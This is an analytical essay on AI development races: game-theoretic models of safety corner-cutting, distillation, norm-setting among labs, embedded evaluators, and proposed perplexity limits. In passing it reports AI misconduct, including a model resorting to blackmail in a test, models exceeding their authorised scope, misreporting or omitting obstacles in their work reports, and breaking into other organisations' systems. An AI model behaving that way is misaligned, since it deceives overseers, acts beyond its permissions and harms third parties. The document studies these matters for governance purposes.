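Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. In return, it accepts an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

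s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

(If the result is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.) Adding teams makes the race more dangerous here because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. With e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

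| µ | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

A larger µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, which makes every case safer or leaves it equally safe. Knowledge has the opposite effect in this table. When capabilities are public, the leading team cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, only the weaker teams take risks, and with five teams a weak one seldom wins, so at µ = 10 five teams are slightly safer than two in that column. But if enmity and µ are both low, public capabilities can be safer than private ones.

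Rivals learn from a release how capable the developer is, and new companies may decide to join the race. In this model, both changes often make a disaster more likely, even if the rivals learn nothing about how to build the system. But the model is an imperfect fit for lasting harm because it has one winner and one possible disaster, whereas several AI companies can sell products at the same time and each can injure people. The model also leaves out time, so it describes how careful the winner is but not how soon it finishes.

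### Firms that can watch each other

In the Oxford model, teams choose their precautions once and cannot react to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the danger stays the same or rises as that gap widens.

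If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can keep to the pace of safety research, and permanent racing is no longer stable. At levels in between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and let α − β be the rate at which both firms' profits grow if they race side by side. Starting level with safety, the firms do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together if:

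effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the real, changing danger does. If profits grow by 10 percent a year in a race and safety research moves at 60 percent of top speed, racing adds only four percentage points a year to profit growth compared with pacing. Both firms would therefore rather pace together than race together if the effective hazard is above 4 percent a year.

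The firms in the model care only about disasters that end their own profits, so smaller lasting harms give them much less reason to slow down. A death after bad medical advice, or the publication of someone's private records, may cost a company very little. The effective hazard from such harms is then close to zero, and the firms race. Compensation claims could change this by making the company bear more of the loss.

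Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion from *Racing to the Precipice* about information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowledge usually does harm because a team can use it only to decide how many corners to cut. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can also use it to check that its rival has slowed down. If firms can hide their progress until they deploy, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because either firm could build up a lead before the other can respond.

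More openness is not always better, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop for good but learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. Longer delays lead the firms to push the technology further. But when trust is moderate, shortening the delay somewhat can at first make early stopping less stable, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

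These results matter for a company that withholds a model but secretly keeps building better ones. Rivals can't distil the withheld model, but they may assume the company is still racing and race as well.

### Chips, leaks and influence

One of the defenders' replies is that computing power and capital determine how fast rivals advance, regardless of who releases what. A company short of chips cannot train a larger model just because a competitor has released an impressive one. Anthropic supports part of this reply when it argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. If the supply of chips determines when rivals reach a capability, q₁ is close to q₀ and the original calculation still holds.

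Chip supply does not fully determine how fast rivals advance, because distillation lets a company achieve more with the chips it has. Releases also influence where investors put their money, since investors watch what sells. Competition can also change how companies use a fixed amount of money and computing power. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and others in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

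Another reply is that private progress leaks anyway. Researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and separate teams often have the same idea. This is plausible for general ideas and for the knowledge that something is possible, but less so for distillation, which requires millions of a model's answers that rivals can't get from rumours.

Defenders also argue that a careful developer that falls behind loses influence to careless ones, which is close to Anthropic's case against pausing unilaterally. The formula can be used to estimate how much influence the company would need. Suppose a release would by itself raise each of the four rivals' probabilities from 0.20 to 0.25, but the company uses its position to promote better safeguards. If it lowers each rival's probability to 0.18, its release reduces the overall probability of harm by 0.02. If it lowers each only to 0.22, the release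 still adds about 0.06. The defender has to show that the influence outweighs the acceleration, and that the company needs this particular release to keep its influence.

### Telling acceleration from a shared trend

Companies that buy similar chips, hire from the same universities and read the same papers will often reach similar results at about the same time, even if none reacts to the others. When a rival launches soon after a careful developer, the timing therefore fits independent progress as well as it fits acceleration. To tell which occurred, investigators need evidence that would differ between the two cases.

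How quickly a rival responds can help show whether a release caused the response or both came from a shared trend. OpenAI had too little time after Anthropic's announcement to build GPT-5.5 in reply, which points to a shared trend. MiniMax moved to a new Claude model within a day of its release. This suggests the release had an effect, since the companies' shared circumstances cannot have changed overnight.

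Researchers could also compare abilities that companies sell openly with abilities that they restrict. If distillation matters a lot, rivals should catch up more slowly on the restricted ones. Epoch AI's estimates fit this pattern. They put open-weight models further behind in hacking, which companies restrict more tightly, than in general ability. But the estimates come from different tests at different dates, and open-weight developers may have worked less on hacking. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by following one ability over time and checking whether rivals fell further behind after the leading companies restricted it.

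Anthropic's sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 offers another test. The security agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. If American companies compared their records from around the withdrawal, they might see whether suspected distillers moved straight to another company's model. If they did, that would suggest one developer's restraint does little to slow them.

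A controlled experiment would most clearly measure the effect of distillation. Researchers could train two copies of the same model with the same computing power, adding a stronger model's answers to the training data of only one copy. If that copy scored four points higher than the other on a test where new models typically gain one point a month, the answers would have been worth about four months of progress. Repeating the experiment with answers from the next-best public model would show how much of that gain depended on the stronger model's release.

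The best evidence on competitive pressure is probably inside the companies. Dated plans and safety-test schedules would show whether a company brought a launch forward, or cut its testing short, in the week after a competitor's announcement. A regulator with the power to request these documents could compare many launches. OpenAI's forecasting exercise would also be more useful if a company repeated it before each major release, published the predicted effects and their sizes, and later compared them with what rivals did.

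The effect on investment would remain the hardest to measure. A release may persuade investors to back a new company whose first model appears two years later. By then those investors will have seen many other releases, and they may not know which one persuaded them.

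## Whether one developer's restraint changes what others do

Rivals react to what a careful developer treats as acceptable as well as to what it builds. If a respected company withholds a dangerous model, other companies may find it harder to justify releasing theirs. If it releases the model, they can cite that release when their own boards, staff or regulators object. Like the acceleration objection, this norm-setting objection applies to step 3 of the defender's argument, the claim that the developer's decision doesn't change what its rivals do.

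A careful company may have more influence of this kind than its market share suggests. Its release of a model suggests to others that responsible people examined the danger and decided to go ahead, which nobody would assume about a reckless company's release.

### What a follower is worth

In the earlier once-only example, the careful developer had a 5 percent chance of causing the harm and each of four rivals had a 20 percent chance. Deploying raised the probability of harm by only 0.02, because the rivals would deploy anyway. Now suppose that all the rivals deploy if the careful developer does, but some hold back if it holds back. Suppose also that a company that holds back cannot cause the harm.

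| Rivals that also hold back | Probability of harm if the developer holds back | What deploying adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.61 |

The developer's influence can matter even when it is uncertain. A one-in-five chance that a single rival would follow it doubles the harm that deploying adds, from about 0.02 to about 0.04. But if any rival is certain to cause the harm anyway, for instance by publishing a dangerous model's weights, it makes no difference how many other companies hold back. When harm accumulates instead, each company that becomes more careful protects its own users even if others don't.

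### How standards rise and fall

Companies copy one another partly because adapting a competitor's published safety policy takes less work than writing a new one. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's. Employees also take ideas with them when they change jobs, and the most sought-after researchers can refuse to work for a company they consider careless. Williams and colleagues add that a good safety record can protect a company's reputation after an accident and give it more say in how governments write later rules.

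Governments can also make a leading company's practice mandatory for firms that would never have copied it. Those firms would struggle to argue that a requirement is impossible if a competitor already meets it.

Weak standards can spread too. Some safety frameworks let a company lower its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker, and Williams and colleagues warn that a single defector could lead many companies to do so at once. Suppose that five companies' models each refuse 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, and one company lets its figure fall to 60. A competitor that had promised only to stay more protective than that company could go down to 61. If the other four all did this, the least careful firm would have set the standard for everyone. (OpenAI's condition about overall risk ought to rule out so large a drop.)

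A company can be the first to lower its safeguards without being reckless. Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release models below its critical threshold, so it may accept weaker safeguards than a company that considers only the risks. Williams and colleagues point out that other companies compare their models with those of Meta and other developers, and might then relax their own safeguards.

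### GPT-2

OpenAI made an early attempt to set a norm of restraint in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version. In May it began releasing the model in stages, from smaller versions to larger ones. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told the US Congress in June that this staged release was a prototype for responsible norms.

OpenAI published the full model in November, after the harms it had feared did not appear. The availability of alternatives probably also contributed to the decision, according to The Decoder. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 that the staged release was not particularly useful in this case because the work was "very easily replicable", but that it might set a precedent for later projects.

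Few companies adopted the practice itself. The Decoder describes how the industry settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an interface and launched ChatGPT to the public, while Meta published the weights of its LLaMA models. OpenAI's example may have encouraged others to think about misuse before a release, but companies had their own reasons to do that, since a model that insults customers or helps criminals is bad for business.

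The link to Anthropic is more direct, since Clark went on to co-found the company, which withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. That shows how a person can carry an idea to a new company, but not that rivals adopt it. Anthropic had test results showing its model was unusually good at hacking, whereas OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were largely speculative. Some researchers had dismissed the GPT-2 decision as a publicity stunt, and a false alarm of that kind can make later restraint less persuasive.

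### From company policies to law

Safety frameworks spread much further. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI published one later that year, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first in February 2025. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues' list of thirteen organisations also included xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, South Korea's Naver, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Shanghai AI Lab. (Williams and Freund later counted twelve companies, perhaps because Shanghai AI Lab is a research institute.)

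The companies clearly copied the format from Anthropic, since a shared worry about dangerous models would probably not have led them to write such similar documents. But Anthropic's example doesn't explain why three of them published in the same month. They had a deadline, because leading developers had promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would publish such policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

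According to Williams and Freund, these frameworks then became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, whose code of practice spells out the relevant duties. SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and the EU code calls for safety and security reports. Both kinds of report resemble the Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced in February 2026. California and the EU had finalized their rules in 2025, so by then the law may also have been influencing Anthropic.

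This is the best evidence that one company's practice can become binding on others. It is weaker evidence about restraint, because a company that meets a framework's conditions can still release its model. Legislators who start from what companies already do may also require less than they otherwise would.

Companies didn't always keep publishing safety information, or publish it promptly. In May 2025, Anthropic product manager Michael Gerstenhaber said in Fortune's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that the company wanted to put pressure on all developers in a "race to the top". That spring, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the report on a model's tests and risks that usually accompanies a launch, because it did not consider it a frontier model. Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Fortune suggested that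 the backlash against Anthropic's frank account of Claude Opus 4, which had resorted to blackmail in a test, might lead other companies to reveal less.

### OpenAI slows down

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, neither of which concerned a competitor's restraint.

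When OpenAI prepared to launch Astra in September, Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to its full hacking abilities. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in a similar way in April, and its example may have made OpenAI's decision easier. But OpenAI's framework already required safeguards for such a model, so OpenAI would have had good reason to limit access even if Anthropic had not.

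Later that month OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what kind of work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development 16 days earlier, and Republican and Democratic politicians had backed limits on AI. This pressure may have raised OpenAI's standards, but a company selling software that acts on its customers' behalf would want to fix the specific faults OpenAI named anyway.

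OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later, a few days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. It had also resumed training its most capable systems, this time without internet access, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model was more likely than the original GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault, though GPT-6.2 may still be better than GPT-6.1 in this respect. OpenAI did show restraint, but only by delaying briefly for repairs, and it may not have fully repaired the fault.

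### Altman matches Amodei's pledge

The best example of one company following another dates from 12 September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and promised that independent evaluators inside Anthropic would have access comparable to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as a response to Anthropic's pledge.

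Both companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, so both had reason to want outside scrutiny. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already investigated the Hugging Face attack. The shared danger probably made Altman more receptive, but it doesn't explain why he chose the same measure on the same day.

The idea soon spread, and on 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company could sign without sharing Amodei's fears. The day before, CBS News had reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives".

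The two companies then carried out their pledges differently. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The first embedded evaluator it named was Accenture, a consulting firm that is also its business partner. Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

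On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The four organisations get some of the internal resources that OpenAI's own researchers use. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

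Mowshowitz welcomes these agreements but concludes that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. If OpenAI was retreating from that pledge, the spread of the norm helped make the retreat possible, because the broader agreement gave OpenAI a less demanding promise to keep.

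Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo has an interest in getting better terms, but the warning applies directly to lasting harm, because an evaluator who finds a danger but cannot delay the release has only improved the public record.

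Employees may also find it harder to press for restraint than the public pledges suggest. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the company dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

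### A proposal for common limits

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behavior. He suggested setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads text as a series of tokens, or fragments, and gives each possible next token a probability. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

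log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

A lower score is better. On OpenAI's own unpublished code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it gave the right token a probability of roughly 37 percent on geometric average. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, or 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, or roughly 50 percent.

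Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledges that publishing these scores shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but he considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify publishing them. He links to Amodei's essay when he makes this argument. In November 2025, OpenAI had already called for leading developers to agree on shared safety principles, as Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*. Amodei's essay may therefore have given new urgency to an idea OpenAI already supported, rather than introduced it.

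Altman endorsed the proposal and connected it to the White House Accord. But Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a starting date, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to the proposal. On 30 November, Mowshowitz (2026) was still calling on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He adds that Anthropic says it prefers to test what models can do but has not named a specific alternative measure.

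The companies would also need to make their scores comparable. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the logarithms for the whole passage add up to −120. A model that divides the passage into 120 tokens scores 1.00. One that divides it into 160 tokens scores 0.75, and its lower score makes it look far more advanced. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Davidmanheim (2026) argues that this would make Anthropic's models seem closer to any limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. Developers could solve this particular problem by dividing the total by the number of characters instead.

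Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a model capable, which is a harder problem. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most of the progress came from later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed that progress. Pachocki also proposes other measurements, but companies would have to agree on those too.

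### Developers that did not follow

These examples have had little visible effect on several of the companies that publish the strongest open-weight models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and France's Mistral were missing from the list of thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025. No Chinese company signed the White House Accord, although an agreement between an American president and American companies was unlikely to include one. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether open-weight developers would accept Pachocki's cap.

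A company without a framework may still take precautions. The norm has also reached at least one Chinese developer, Shanghai AI Lab, which was on the list. Z.ai was not, but it has since helped write a risk framework, and its staged release of GLM-5.3 broadly resembled OpenAI's release of GPT-2 and Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview. Z.ai may have learned from those releases, or it may have reacted to its own model's high scores on hacking tests, but in either case it then published the weights.

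Open-weight developers have more to lose than closed ones if they follow another developer's decision to withhold a model. A closed developer that withholds a model from the public can still sell it to selected customers, as Anthropic planned to do with Mythos Preview. An open-weight developer would have to give up publishing weights, which its business and reputation depend on. It may copy the testing, the paperwork and a short delay but still refuse to keep a model closed.

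### Anthropic's retreat

Anthropic, the company that did the most to establish safety frameworks, has concluded that its example isn't enough. In February 2026 it dropped its implied promise to pause on its own. Williams and Freund explain that it will now adopt the stronger safeguards it recommends to the whole industry only if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead.

If every company adopted that rule, each could wait for the others indefinitely, so one has to act first without a guarantee that the others will follow. Amodei did so in September with the pledge on evaluators, and Altman followed at once. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than withholding a product, so Altman's quick response is weak evidence of how rivals would respond if a developer withheld one.

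Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted collective action. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release is unlikely to have the same effect. Williams and Freund also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. A commitment that nobody expects a company to honour cannot set a norm of restraint. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

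They also feared that other companies would use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI has since paused training and added safeguards, so its conduct gives no clear sign of this. But the Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI strong reasons to take those steps, and may have hidden any weakening effect of Anthropic's retreat.

In November 2026 Axios reported that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI considered their companies' unreleased models too dangerous, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent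 model to strengthen its security.

The first part of Anthropic's reply is correct about some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. The attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was still testing, so a norm that covered only public releases would not have prevented it.

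Withholding a model protects people from harms that depend on outside access to it, provided that nobody steals it. For example, if Anthropic lets only its staff use a chatbot and keeps the weights to itself, patients cannot follow fatal advice from that chatbot and strangers cannot download it.

### Evidence that the norm reaches open weights

A late release is weak evidence of restraint, since companies often miss deadlines for ordinary reasons. It would be stronger evidence if an open-weight developer with a finished model postponed publication, named the danger and lost customers as a result. If it applied the same test or threshold that a closed competitor had used shortly before, imitation would be a more likely explanation than coincidence, especially if the developer had not had an accident of its own.

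The length of future delays would also help show why Z.ai delays its releases. Z.ai waited two weeks with GLM-5.3, while many of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired months after their discovery. If Z.ai held back a more dangerous model until defenders had fixed enough of the known flaws, it would be accepting a disadvantage for other people's safety. Another two-week wait would look more like a routine step in a launch.

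Hosting sites could extend the norm to developers that nobody has persuaded to follow it. Hugging Face, for example, could refuse to host the weights of highly capable models unless the developer had published the results of specified safety tests. Researchers could then see whether developers ran the tests or moved to another site.

A single exception to a norm of restraint is enough to cause a once-only harm. The strongest evidence of such a norm would therefore be that several open-weight developers are known to have a dangerous capability and none of them has published it a year later.
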